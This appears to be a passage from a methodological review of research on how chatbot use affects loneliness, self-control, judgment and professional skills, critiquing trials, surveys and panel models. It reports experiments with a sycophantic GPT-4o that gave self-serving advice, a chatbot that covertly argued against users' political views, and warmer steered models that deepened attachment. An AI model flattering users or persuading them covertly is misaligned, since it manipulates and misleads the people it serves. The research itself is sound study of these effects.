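Problematic AI use and time spent with AI come closer to measuring self-control. At follow-up, problematic use was 0.12 standard deviations lower in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 14-day group also reported spending less time with AI, by 0.43 standard deviations. Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, recorded use did not differ significantly between the groups, but that estimate was too imprecise to confirm or contradict the self-reports. Even if the 14-day group did use AI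 less, that would be a sign of self-control only in people who wanted to use it less.

### How deactivation experiments can mislead

The paper's main text has no section on limitations, but its methods have several. The most serious is uneven attrition, with 86% of the 14-day group completing the final survey compared with 74% of the one-day group. This may be because the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI, while the one-day group could earn $5.71.

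If the one-day group had stayed at the same rate, about 37 more of its members would have finished. Suppose those 37 had become half a standard deviation less lonely than the rest of their group, perhaps because they dropped out when their social lives got busy. Including them would have shrunk the difference at the end of the trial by about 0.07, which is most of the effect. If the people who left were instead unusually lonely, the true effect would be larger than the reported one. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to account for dropouts and got similar results, but reweighting corrects only for measured differences.

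Among participants who finished, 81% of the 14-day group complied fully with the rules, compared with 92% of the one-day group. The true figures may be lower, because participants who used a different assistant on their phones would have gone unnoticed unless they admitted it, which could have cost them the bonus. Secret use makes the two groups more alike, so it would usually hide an effect of giving up AI. In trials that give people AI, secret use by the control group would usually hide an effect of using it.

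Demand effects are harder to rule out. Participants know when they have given up AI, and those who go two weeks without it may report feeling better because they expect to. The comparison group gave up AI for a day, which was meant to reduce this problem by giving both groups some experience of quitting. Emotional state and well-being did not improve significantly, which is also mildly reassuring, because participants who wanted to please the researchers would probably have reported better moods as well.

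Finally, participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Of 7,900 ChatGPT users screened, 2,895 were willing, and 1,250 met all the criteria. A manager whose job depends on an AI assistant would probably refuse, as would someone who feels unable to stop. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the people whose loss of control would be most worrying. Paying more would bring in some of them, but it would also give participants a stronger reason to hide their use.

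In the trial, loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but the effect did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it. Both long-standing and recent users were randomly assigned to 14 days or one, so this is better evidence than simply comparing the two groups. It still does not show that years of use caused the difference, because early adopters may have had fewer social contacts to begin with, or more room to add them.

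### A month of daily conversations

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, studied 981 adults who agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team, which included OpenAI researchers, randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a way of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or whatever they liked).

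Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and people socialized slightly less. Since every participant used ChatGPT, the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

After adjusting for time spent using the chatbot, people who used a voice scored slightly lower on loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use than people who typed. But the voice itself affected how long people used the chatbot. Those with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those with text. At six minutes a day, the adjusted comparison therefore matches typical users of the engaging voice with unusually keen text users, which partly undoes the randomization.

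In the trial's best-known result, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, socialized less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after adjusting for their starting scores. Participants chose how long to use it beyond five minutes, so this comparison was not randomized. Their average use ranged from one to 28 minutes a day.

Suppose one participant's marriage breaks down in the second week. She becomes lonelier, sees fewer friends, and starts talking to ChatGPT for 20 minutes a day. The breakup caused both the loneliness and the use, but in the data she looks like someone harmed by heavy use. Adjusting for how lonely she was at the start does not correct for this, because the breakup came later. Emotional dependence is even harder to interpret, because people who feel they need a chatbot will use it more.

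To test whether heavy use causes harm, researchers would have to randomly assign how much people use a chatbot, for example by asking some to talk to it for five minutes a day and others for 30. They would then compare the groups as assigned, even if some people talked for more or less time than they were asked to. Comparing the voice conditions is not a substitute for this test, because a voice changes the conversation as well as its length.

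### Wanting an AI more while liking it less

In addiction research, "liking" is the pleasure people get from something and "wanting" is their drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but people can come to want something more while enjoying it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

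The researchers made five versions of one language model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager to form a bond. They did this with a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity to make it warmer or subtracted to make it colder. They randomly assigned each participant one version, with or without memory of earlier conversations, and either emotional or political topics.

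At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to four points. Yet sadness when conversations ended, which Kirk and colleagues used as a measure of attachment, rose over the month, and faster with the warm versions. Much of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the AI. Users of the warm versions also ended the month about six points out of 100 more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. The moderately warm version generally had a stronger effect than the warmest.

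None of this shows a loss of self-control. The researchers set the schedule, so participants had little opportunity to talk for longer than they meant to. As one measure of behavior, the trial let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI at the end, and 44% did. On average, people with warm versions were not significantly more likely to do so than people with cold ones.

Kirk and colleagues compared these participants with another 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once. The daily users had about twice the odds of saying goodbye. But the researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of randomly assigning people to them, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

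The paper also classified 23% of the daily users as showing signs of dependency, because their wanting had risen while their liking had fallen. By the paper's percentages, wanting rose in 68% of people and liking fell in about 41%. If the two changes were unrelated, 28% of people would show both, so the 23% figure is not evidence of a distinct group of dependent users. In the randomized comparison, about one more person fell into this category for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. That is some evidence of an average effect, but it does not show which people the warm AI had made dependent.

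Warm and cold AI had no detectable difference in their effects on emotional health. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but a very small difference. The trial had no randomized group without AI, so both kinds could still have had the same effect on emotional health.

### Three weeks with an AI that agrees

The three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* included a group that had no AI conversations. The rest of its 1,364 American participants had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o.

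The main results compare the sycophantic version with the neutral one. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who had used the sycophantic AI (d = 0.19). The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20), although both groups spent about as much time with other people.

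The measure closest to judgment was intellectual humility, roughly the willingness to accept that one may be wrong. The sycophantic AI had no detectable effect on it (d = 0.01), and its users felt no more certain of their views than users of the neutral AI. But they reported stronger intentions to act on its advice, which was less considerate of others and more focused on the user. This could lead to worse decisions even if people's ability to judge stayed the same.

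In a separate study of 1,099 people in the same paper, participants who had one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person in a conflict more than those who talked to the neutral AI. This makes it a little more plausible that the critical AI accounted for some of the gap in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, though the two papers measured different things.

Participants did not know which version they had, an advantage over deactivation studies, in which participants know their assignment. Members of the group without AI had no conversations to complete between the surveys, but they did not have to give up the chatbots they already used, so the group is a weaker comparison than its name suggests.

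### Intelligence tests and fake news

Few trials of this length have tested thinking directly. In *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change*, Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues (2025) gave 30 adults eight sessions of crosswords, logic problems, reading and similar tasks over four weeks. Half could use ChatGPT. Before and after the sessions, everyone took four parts of a standard intelligence test without ChatGPT. These covered arithmetic, vocabulary, finding what is missing from a picture, and explaining what two words have in common.

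ChatGPT users did better on several of the practice tasks, but the change in their intelligence scores did not differ significantly from the other group's. Both groups improved in arithmetic and picture completion, probably because they had taken the same tests five weeks earlier.

With 15 people per group, this trial could have missed a large effect. Even if scores before and after correlated at 0.8, ChatGPT would have had to change scores by about 0.65 standard deviations, or ten IQ points, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than three times the loss in the larger of the fraction experiments described earlier. The exposure was also slight, at most about eight hours in total, and people are unlikely to lose vocabulary in a month. Benítez and colleagues call the study a pilot and acknowledge its limited power, yet they conclude that "AI optimizes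 how we perform, not how we think." The data are too weak to support the claim about how we think.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested a skill much closer to judgment. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake, discussed them with an AI that tried to correct their mistakes, and then judged new ones alone.

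People were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the AI's help. When they then judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, and nearly all of the decline was on fake items. The paper suggests that AI may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term.

Everyone in the study used the AI, so there was no control group. People might have done just as badly after three sessions without it, because they were bored or the later items were harder. The judgments people made at the start of each session, before using the AI, are a better test of lasting harm. Performance on these fell by only 6.8 points, with an interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7. Rani and colleagues accept that tiredness or a brief dependence on the AI may explain at least part of the steeper fall later in each session. The analysis also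 leaves out 38 of the 105 people recruited, most of whom dropped out. The study is therefore weak evidence that people got worse at spotting fake news, though it gives little sign that they learned to do it.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

An AI could also influence what people believe without weakening their ability to reason. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether small nudges add up, one of the long-term risks that Mitchell and colleagues list. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against a randomly chosen group's views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject arose naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation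 at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with an interval from about zero to 0.07. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have an effect of about 1 percentage point and the open conversation about 21. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect of the hidden persuasion grew over time.

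One reason is that people rarely talked about anything relevant. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. But even among people who received the hidden arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.07. A passing mention is probably much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject.

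The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. They canceled a survey planned for four weeks later because the hidden effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted. In an earlier test on the same platform, they told people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favored it. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

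This trial avoids some of the others' problems because it had a large comparison group using the same chatbot, and 81% of each group completed the final survey. But its participants were unusual, since only about one in a thousand invited voters enrolled, and they knew they might encounter persuasive information. A change of opinion on basic income also doesn't show worse judgment, because the question has no correct answer. Researchers could test judgment by having the chatbot make false claims that people could check, and recording whether they did.

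### Is it ethical to give people an AI that may harm them?

Making a trial better at detecting harm may also make it more harmful to participants. In the trial of sycophantic AI, the researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, because uncritical agreement could then do real harm. This made any effect easier to detect, but some participants may have followed the advice.

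Consent only partly protects participants. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information but did not name the topic, because that would have defeated the purpose of the experiment. They also set up alerts for unsafe conversations, and Kirk and colleagues monitored participants throughout their trial.

Researchers can reasonably argue that participants already get much of this exposure at home. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was somewhat warmer than their unmodified model, though less warm than the one that produced the most attachment. Giving someone a similar model for ten minutes a day, with monitoring, probably adds little risk. The argument is much weaker for extreme versions or for people already in distress.

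Deactivation avoids exposing anyone to a suspected harm, but it can take away something people need. Two weeks without ChatGPT may only inconvenience someone who uses it for recipes and reports, but two weeks without a companion could be dangerous for someone who talks to it every night because she has nobody else. Researchers most need to understand users like her. No ethics committee should let them assign a lonely teenager to spend a year using a companion designed to keep her talking, so evidence about that kind of use will have to come mostly from people who chose it themselves.

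## What can be learned from people who choose how much AI they use?

Observational studies, in which researchers measure people's AI use without trying to change it, can cover years of ordinary use. But heavy and light users may have differed from the start, so a gap in their scores is hard to interpret.

Most of this research is at an early stage. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 584 empirical papers that looked for such effects, gathered in a search that ended in August 2025. Only 21 were about AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports.

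### Surveys taken once

For *AI Tools in Society* (2025), Gerlich surveyed 666 adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through social media. People who used AI tools more often scored lower on critical thinking. The paper reports the correlation as −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another. The −0.49 figure is more plausible, because a correlation of −0.68 would mean that AI use alone explained 46% of the variance in critical thinking, while Gerlich's regression, which included AI use and seven other terms, explained only 24%.

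Gerlich's survey measured how people rate their own critical thinking, not how well they think. He based his questions partly on an established test, but people rated themselves on all eight critical-thinking questions, for example on how often they evaluate their sources and how confident they are that they can spot fake news. Someone who reasons badly without realizing it could get a high score. Four of the eight questions also mention AI, such as one about questioning the assumptions behind information that AI provides. A person who distrusts AI will probably use it less and score higher on these four questions, even if she reasons no better than anyone else.

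*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities, again using only self-reports. In its path model, students whose routine AI use was one standard deviation higher were predicted to score 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection (monitoring one's own understanding), 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the need to understand why something works. The last figure is doubtful because the paper reports it as −0.21 with a confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.34, which contains only positive values.

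Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that students may enter a "cognitive debt cycle", in which they hand over their thinking to AI, lose the habit of thinking, and then need AI more. They surveyed each student only once, so they could not observe anyone going through this cycle, and they acknowledge that their results are associations.

Results from other surveys differ even on whether heavier AI use goes with better or worse critical thinking. In *Enhancing or Hindering?*, Chinese university students who used generative AI more reported better critical thinking. Yan, Fang and Zou (2026) call the evidence "sharply divided" in *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking*.

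### Why might heavy users score lower anyway?

People who find careful thinking difficult or unpleasant may use AI more for that reason. *Supportive University Climate and AI Dependence Among Undergraduates* similarly treats weak self-control as a source of AI dependence, but a correlation between the two could also mean that AI weakens self-control. A single survey cannot show which explanation is right.

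A third factor may also affect both AI use and critical thinking. Gerlich's youngest participants used AI the most and rated their critical thinking lowest, but people their age might have given themselves the lowest ratings even before chatbots existed. Researchers can adjust for such factors only if they measured them. In Gerlich's survey, education had a correlation of −0.34 with AI use and 0.34 with critical thinking, so adjusting for it would only reduce the correlation between AI use and critical thinking from −0.49 to about −0.42. The survey did not measure other possible factors, such as how rushed people are at work.

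Finally, the same questionnaire measures both the supposed cause and effect. Most people estimate their AI use poorly, and a wish to make a good impression could distort both answers, as it could with self-reports of impulsiveness and drinking. Choudhuri and colleagues checked for such a bias by testing whether a single factor lay behind all the answers. The factor explained about 27% of the variance, below their 50% threshold for concern. But this test could easily miss a bias large enough to produce a modest correlation.

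### Following the same people

A panel study surveys or tests the same people in two or more waves, so researchers can see whether heavy AI use came before a low score or after it. They often analyze the results with a cross-lagged panel model. For AI use and judgment, one half of the model is:

later judgment = *a* × earlier judgment + *b* × earlier AI use + error

The other half predicts later AI use from the same two earlier measures. If *b* is negative, heavier users scored lower on judgment in the second wave than lighter users who had the same scores in the first. Researchers often interpret this difference as the effect of AI use.

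*A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015) showed that this interpretation can be wrong when people differ in lasting ways. Suppose half of a large group of managers use an AI assistant heavily and half use it lightly. The heavy users' usual judgment scores average 60 and the light users' average 70, with a standard deviation of 5 within each half. Each day, a manager's score differs from her usual score by a random amount, again with a standard deviation of 5. Nobody's usual score changes.

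| | Average in January | Average in June | June average of those who scored 65 in January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 60 | 60 | 62.5 |
| Light users | 70 | 70 | 67.5 |

Most heavy users who scored 65 in January were having a good day, and most light users who scored 65 were having a bad one. By June, both groups have moved back toward their usual scores. The cross-lagged model compares people with the same January score, so it gives a *b* of −5 points. A researcher would conclude that heavy use lowers managers' scores by five points in six months, even though nobody's usual score has fallen.

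*Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* reports simulations with realistic assumptions in which the model was very likely to show effects that did not exist. It could also underestimate real ones.

### Separating people from changes

Hamaker and colleagues proposed a model that splits each score into parts:

score = everyone's average in that wave + the person's stable difference from that average + a temporary deviation

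The stable difference is called a random intercept. The model splits AI use in the same way and estimates cross-lagged effects only from the temporary deviations. These effects show whether a manager who uses AI more than is usual for her in one wave scores lower than usual in the next. In the invented example, the 10-point gap would count as a stable difference between people, and *b* would be about zero, provided the managers' AI use varied enough to estimate it.

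The two models can lead to very different conclusions. *Student engagement and self-regulated learning across standard and AI-enhanced flipped learning* fitted a model with random intercepts to three waves of data from students in a course that included AI. Students who generally took more initiative in class also generally planned and checked their own learning more, with a correlation of 0.73. But a rise or fall in either measure did not significantly predict a later change in the other.

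The random-intercept model needs at least three waves of data, but many panel studies of AI have only two. *Re-examining the pain–depression vicious cycle in knee osteoarthritis* explains that two waves are too few to separate a person's stable level from their deviations around it. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* cites a warning that results from small samples can be unstable with fewer than four waves.

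Even with enough waves, the model controls only for causes that stay constant. *Inconclusive effects between executive functions and symptoms of psychiatric disorders* notes that the model tends to produce false effects when a gradually changing factor influences both measures. For example, a difficult year at work could increase a manager's AI use and impair her judgment.

The model can also miss real harm. If three years of AI use weakened the manager's judgment before the study began, and it has stayed weak, her low scores will look like a stable trait. *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* (Hamaker, 2023) reports a related argument from defenders of the older model, that many psychological theories concern longer-lasting differences. Such differences do matter, but the older model cannot show whether AI caused them. If a random-intercept study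 finds no effect, AI use may still have done slow, cumulative damage.

### What have panel studies of AI found?

*AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* followed 372 medical students over three waves and bears more directly on judgment than most panel studies. Students' critical-thinking scores were very stable, with coefficients of 0.71 and 0.74 from one wave to the next. Lasting differences between students probably explain much of that stability. Such differences make an ordinary cross-lagged model misleading, but the researchers used one anyway. With three waves of data, they could check their results by adding random intercepts.

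Two longer studies of AI companionship measured loneliness and well-being rather than judgment or self-control. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. After adjusting for earlier well-being and later use, they found no significant direct link between how intensively people used the companions at the start and their well-being a year later (−0.03 standard deviations). The results were similar for using chatbots as companions and for telling them personal things.

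Zhang and colleagues did find small indirect links, of −0.02 to −0.03. These combine two steps. Heavy users at the start tended to still be heavy users a year later, and heavy users at that point had lower well-being. The researchers think the main reason is that heavy users spent less time with other people in person. But the second step compares answers people gave in the same survey, so a breakup during the year, for example, could explain the heavy use, the reduced time with others and the lower well-being. With only two survey waves, the researchers also could not separate stable differences between people from changes within them.

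Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, used data from four surveys given four months apart. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), 2,149 adults in four English-speaking countries answered at least one survey, and 979 answered all four. At any one time, 26% to 30% used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice about life decisions.

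People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated afterward. The second result came from a single question. When Folk and Dunn used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer significantly predicted a loss of connection. Chatbots may affect feelings of isolation in particular, or the link between increased use and later isolation may have been due to chance. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

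### How much depends on the analyst?

Social media researchers have more experience with results that depend on the measure used. For *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed three large surveys covering 355,358 adolescents in the United States and United Kingdom. They listed the defensible ways to analyze each survey, which differed in choices such as which questions to count as technology use, which to count as well-being, and what to adjust for. One survey allowed more than 600 million combinations of these choices, so they ran a sample of them.

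Technology appeared harmful under some combinations, neutral under others, and beneficial under the rest. Overall the association was negative, but technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.06. Regularly eating potatoes had nearly as negative an association with well-being. With a correlation this small, two honest teams could publish opposite conclusions from the same data.

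Researchers studying AI face similar choices. Suppose a team has three measures of AI use, four measures of judgment, four reasonable sets of factors to adjust for, and two ways to handle people who dropped out. The team could then run 96 different analyses. Even if AI has no effect, about five of them should be statistically significant by chance.

Zhang and colleagues found small indirect links through continued use, with p-values of 0.025, 0.037 and 0.048, so a slightly different analysis might have put some of them above the usual threshold of 0.05. Gerlich's correlation is too large to disappear so easily, and the main doubt about it is what his questions measure. Researchers can limit this problem by committing to one analysis before they see the data, or by running all the reasonable ones and reporting the full range, as Orben and Przybylski did.

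### When AI arrives for other reasons

In a natural experiment, something outside people's control changes whether they use AI. Suppose a company gives an assistant to its northern offices in March and its southern offices in September, because that is when their software contracts expire. It tests all its managers in February and August, and they work without AI on both tests. The northern managers' average falls from 70 to 66, and the southern managers' falls from 70 to 69. The southern managers had no assistant yet, so their one-point fall must have another cause. Subtracting it from the northern managers' four-point fall gives an estimated loss of three points from the assistant. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant, which would be doubtful if the company had started with the north because managers there were struggling.

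The most striking evidence of deskilling comes from a study that resembles this one but has no equivalent of the southern offices. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland who use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In late 2021, the centers introduced a specialized AI system, not a chatbot, that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The date of each procedure determined whether the system was on, so doctors continued to do many procedures without it.

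| Procedures | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

In procedures without AI, adenoma detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Unlike almost all research on chatbots, the study measured how well professionals did their real work, where a missed adenoma can harm a patient.

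But the centers' workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which allowed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, even though the researchers excluded the first 100 at each center after the AI was introduced. Doctors may have been more rushed, although the suspension of screening would have freed some of their time.

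The patients may also have differed. The later group was slightly younger, which would lower detection, but included more men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The researchers could not adjust fully for why patients had come, because they did not know the reason in 37% of cases. If the people on the waiting list were less likely to have adenomas, detection would have fallen even if the doctors were just as skilled as before.

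The results with AI give some support to that explanation. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. If AI had helped as much here, and the only other change was that doctors had become worse without it, detection with AI should have been about 36%. It was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved before they had AI. Something may therefore have reduced detection whether or not the AI was on. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them, too, had become worse at working without it.

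Another weakness is that the interval treats the 1,443 patients as independent, although they shared 19 doctors. Much of the decline came from the five female doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate among the 14 men fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women's rate had not changed, the overall fall would have been about two points instead of six. Detection also fell most at the centers where it started highest, which Budzyń and colleagues say could be regression to the mean.

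In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. Another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, seems to provide evidence against deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, calls its findings "a reassuring signal".

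Even if AI caused the decline, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when working without it, rather than less skilled. Doctors used to a system that marks suspicious spots might search the screen less carefully on days when it is off, but recover quickly if it were removed for good. Researchers could have learned more if some centers had introduced the AI a year later than others, but all four introduced it within three weeks of each other.

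Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a more gradual rollout in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). They analyzed data on 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI tool to different agents at different times. The tool suggested replies to customers, and agents who had it resolved about 15% more problems per hour. During outages, agents who had used the tool for some time still worked faster than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learned from its suggestions.

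Newer and less skilled agents gained most from the tool, while the most experienced ones became slightly faster but did slightly worse work with it. So the results may not apply to a veteran manager, who has less to learn from an assistant and more skill to lose. Outages are still a promising way to study people like her, because they create an unassisted test that nobody has volunteered or prepared for. To learn about her judgment, researchers would have to record the quality of her decisions during the outage as well as their speed.

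## What does asking people several times a day add?

Outages show how people cope without AI during ordinary work, but they are rare and researchers can't schedule them. In experience sampling, researchers send people short questions or tasks several times a day for days or weeks, and ask only about the present moment or the last hour or so. This relies much less on memory than a survey does. The manager may not know how many decisions she left to her assistant this year, but she can probably say whether she left one to it before lunch.

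The prompts usually arrive on a phone at random times, so that people cannot prepare for them and researchers get a fair sample of the day. Each person supplies dozens of reports, which researchers often analyze with a multilevel model:

score at one moment = the person's usual score + her reaction × (AI use at that moment − her usual AI use) + error

The manager's reaction is how much her score tends to differ when she uses AI more than she usually does. The model estimates the average reaction and how much reactions vary from person to person. Like other within-person comparisons, this one controls for lasting differences between people but not for temporary circumstances, such as a deadline that makes the manager both use AI more and think less carefully.

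### A week of temptations

*Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012), a study of ordinary desires, is a good model for measuring self-control this way. It analyzed reports from 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, most of them students. For a week, each carried a BlackBerry that signaled seven times a day, at a random moment in each two-hour block. People reported whether they felt a desire or had felt one in the last half hour, how strong it was, whether they had tried to resist it, whether they had acted on it, and how much it conflicted with their other goals. They completed 92% of the questionnaires, perhaps partly because those who completed more than 80% received movie passes.

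Participants reported 7,827 desires, most often to eat, sleep or drink. About 47% of the desires conflicted at least mildly with another goal, and people tried to resist 42%. They acted on 17% of the desires they resisted and 70% of those they did not. This difference does not show how well resistance works, because people chose which desires to resist. The 17% may also be too low, since someone who was resisting a cigarette when the signal came could have lit one ten minutes later.

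People were worst at resisting media use, such as social networking and checking email. In *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist* (Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister, 2012), which used the same data, they acted on 42% of the media desires they tried to resist. Talking to an AI companion would probably fit this category better than any other in the study.

People with high scores on the Self-Control Scale had fewer conflicts and tried to resist less often, but they did not succeed more often when they resisted. A researcher who recorded only failed resistance would therefore miss much of what sets them apart. People tried to resist 28% of desires when someone around them was already doing what they wanted to do, and 38% otherwise. A manager whose whole office uses assistants may therefore be less inclined to resist using hers.

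### What to ask AI users

To study AI use, researchers could send six prompts a day for two weeks, each asking about the past hour.

| Question | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Did you face a decision or a hard task? | How often the other questions could apply |
| Did you try it yourself first? | Willingness to try, and self-control if she had meant to do it herself |
| Did you ask an AI? | Use, which is not a harm in itself |
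| Did you check the answer, and how? | Judgment, in part |
| Did you use the AI for longer, or for more, than you meant to? | Self-control |

The second and fifth questions make sense only if researchers know what the manager intended to do, so a prompt each morning should ask for her plans. Hofmann and colleagues' question about conflict is also worth borrowing, because giving the assistant a routine reminder to write was not a failure of self-control if she had no reason to write it herself.

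The question about checking measures how often a user checks the AI's answers, but more checking is not always better. Good judgment means checking when an error is likely or would be serious, so the survey should also ask how much a mistake would have mattered. Only a test with planted errors would show whether the user's checking catches them.

### How repetition buys reliability

A single report says little about what someone is usually like, because so much depends on the moment. Averaging many reports cancels much of this variation. If one report has a reliability of *r*, the standard formula for the average of *k* reports is:

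reliability of the average = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If *r* is only 0.20, the average of 5 reports has a reliability of 0.56 and the average of 40 has 0.91. The formula assumes that errors are independent, so 40 reports spread over a month are usually better than 40 from one week.

A report counts toward *k* only if the question applies to it. Six prompts a day for two weeks is 84 prompts. If the manager answers 85% of them, reports a hard task in 40% of her answers, and asked an AI about half of those tasks, she will report on checking only about 14 times, so *k* is about 14. At the same *r* of 0.20, the reliability of her average is 0.78.

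Each person's failure rate is harder to estimate when failures are rare. In Hofmann and colleagues' study, the average person reported 38 desires, tried to resist about 16 and gave in to about three of those. A failure rate based on 16 attempts is typically off by about nine percentage points, so readers cannot tell with much confidence from the study whose resistance usually failed.

### Why one person's reaction is harder to measure

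Suppose each prompt includes a brief unassisted test, scored from 0 to 100. People's usual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each person's scores vary from moment to moment with a standard deviation of 20 points. A single score then has a reliability of 0.20, as above.

Researchers estimate the manager's reaction to AI by subtracting her average score at moments without AI from her average soon after using it. This difference is noisier than either average. People probably also differ less in their reactions than in their usual scores. The table assumes that true reactions have a standard deviation of 4 points and that half of all reports follow AI use.

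| Reports per person | Reliability of her average score | Reliability of her reaction to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 40 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

With 40 reports per person, researchers could rank people very well by their usual scores, but hardly at all by how much their scores change after AI use. If only 4 of the 40 reports followed AI use, the reliability of that change would fall to about 0.13. For someone who uses AI all day, researchers would have no reports without recent AI use to compare with the rest.

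The average reaction is much easier to estimate. With 200 people and 40 reports each, its standard error would be only about half a point.

### Five-minute tests on a phone

People can take short tests on their phones as well as answer questions. For *Measuring self-regulation in everyday life* (2022), Zech, Waltmann and colleagues gave 488 people in Germany with mild to moderate alcohol use disorder four tasks, each presented as a game of about five minutes. Participants did each task twice at home on the same day, and 373 did them again three weeks later. The table shows the reliability (ICC) of the scores.

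| Task | Same day, sessions scored separately | Same day, one model for both sessions | Three weeks apart, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a response | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Working memory, four scores | 0.34 to 0.43 | 0.51 to 0.64 | 0.51 to 0.63 |
| Risk taking, three scores | 0.52 to 0.65 | 0.73 to 0.80 | 0.61 to 0.70 |
| Gathering information before deciding | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The single model pulls each person's earlier and later scores toward each other, so part of the higher agreement comes from the method itself. Zech and colleagues cite a simulation in which such models gave more accurate scores. But a researcher looking for decline should be wary of the method because it could understate that decline.

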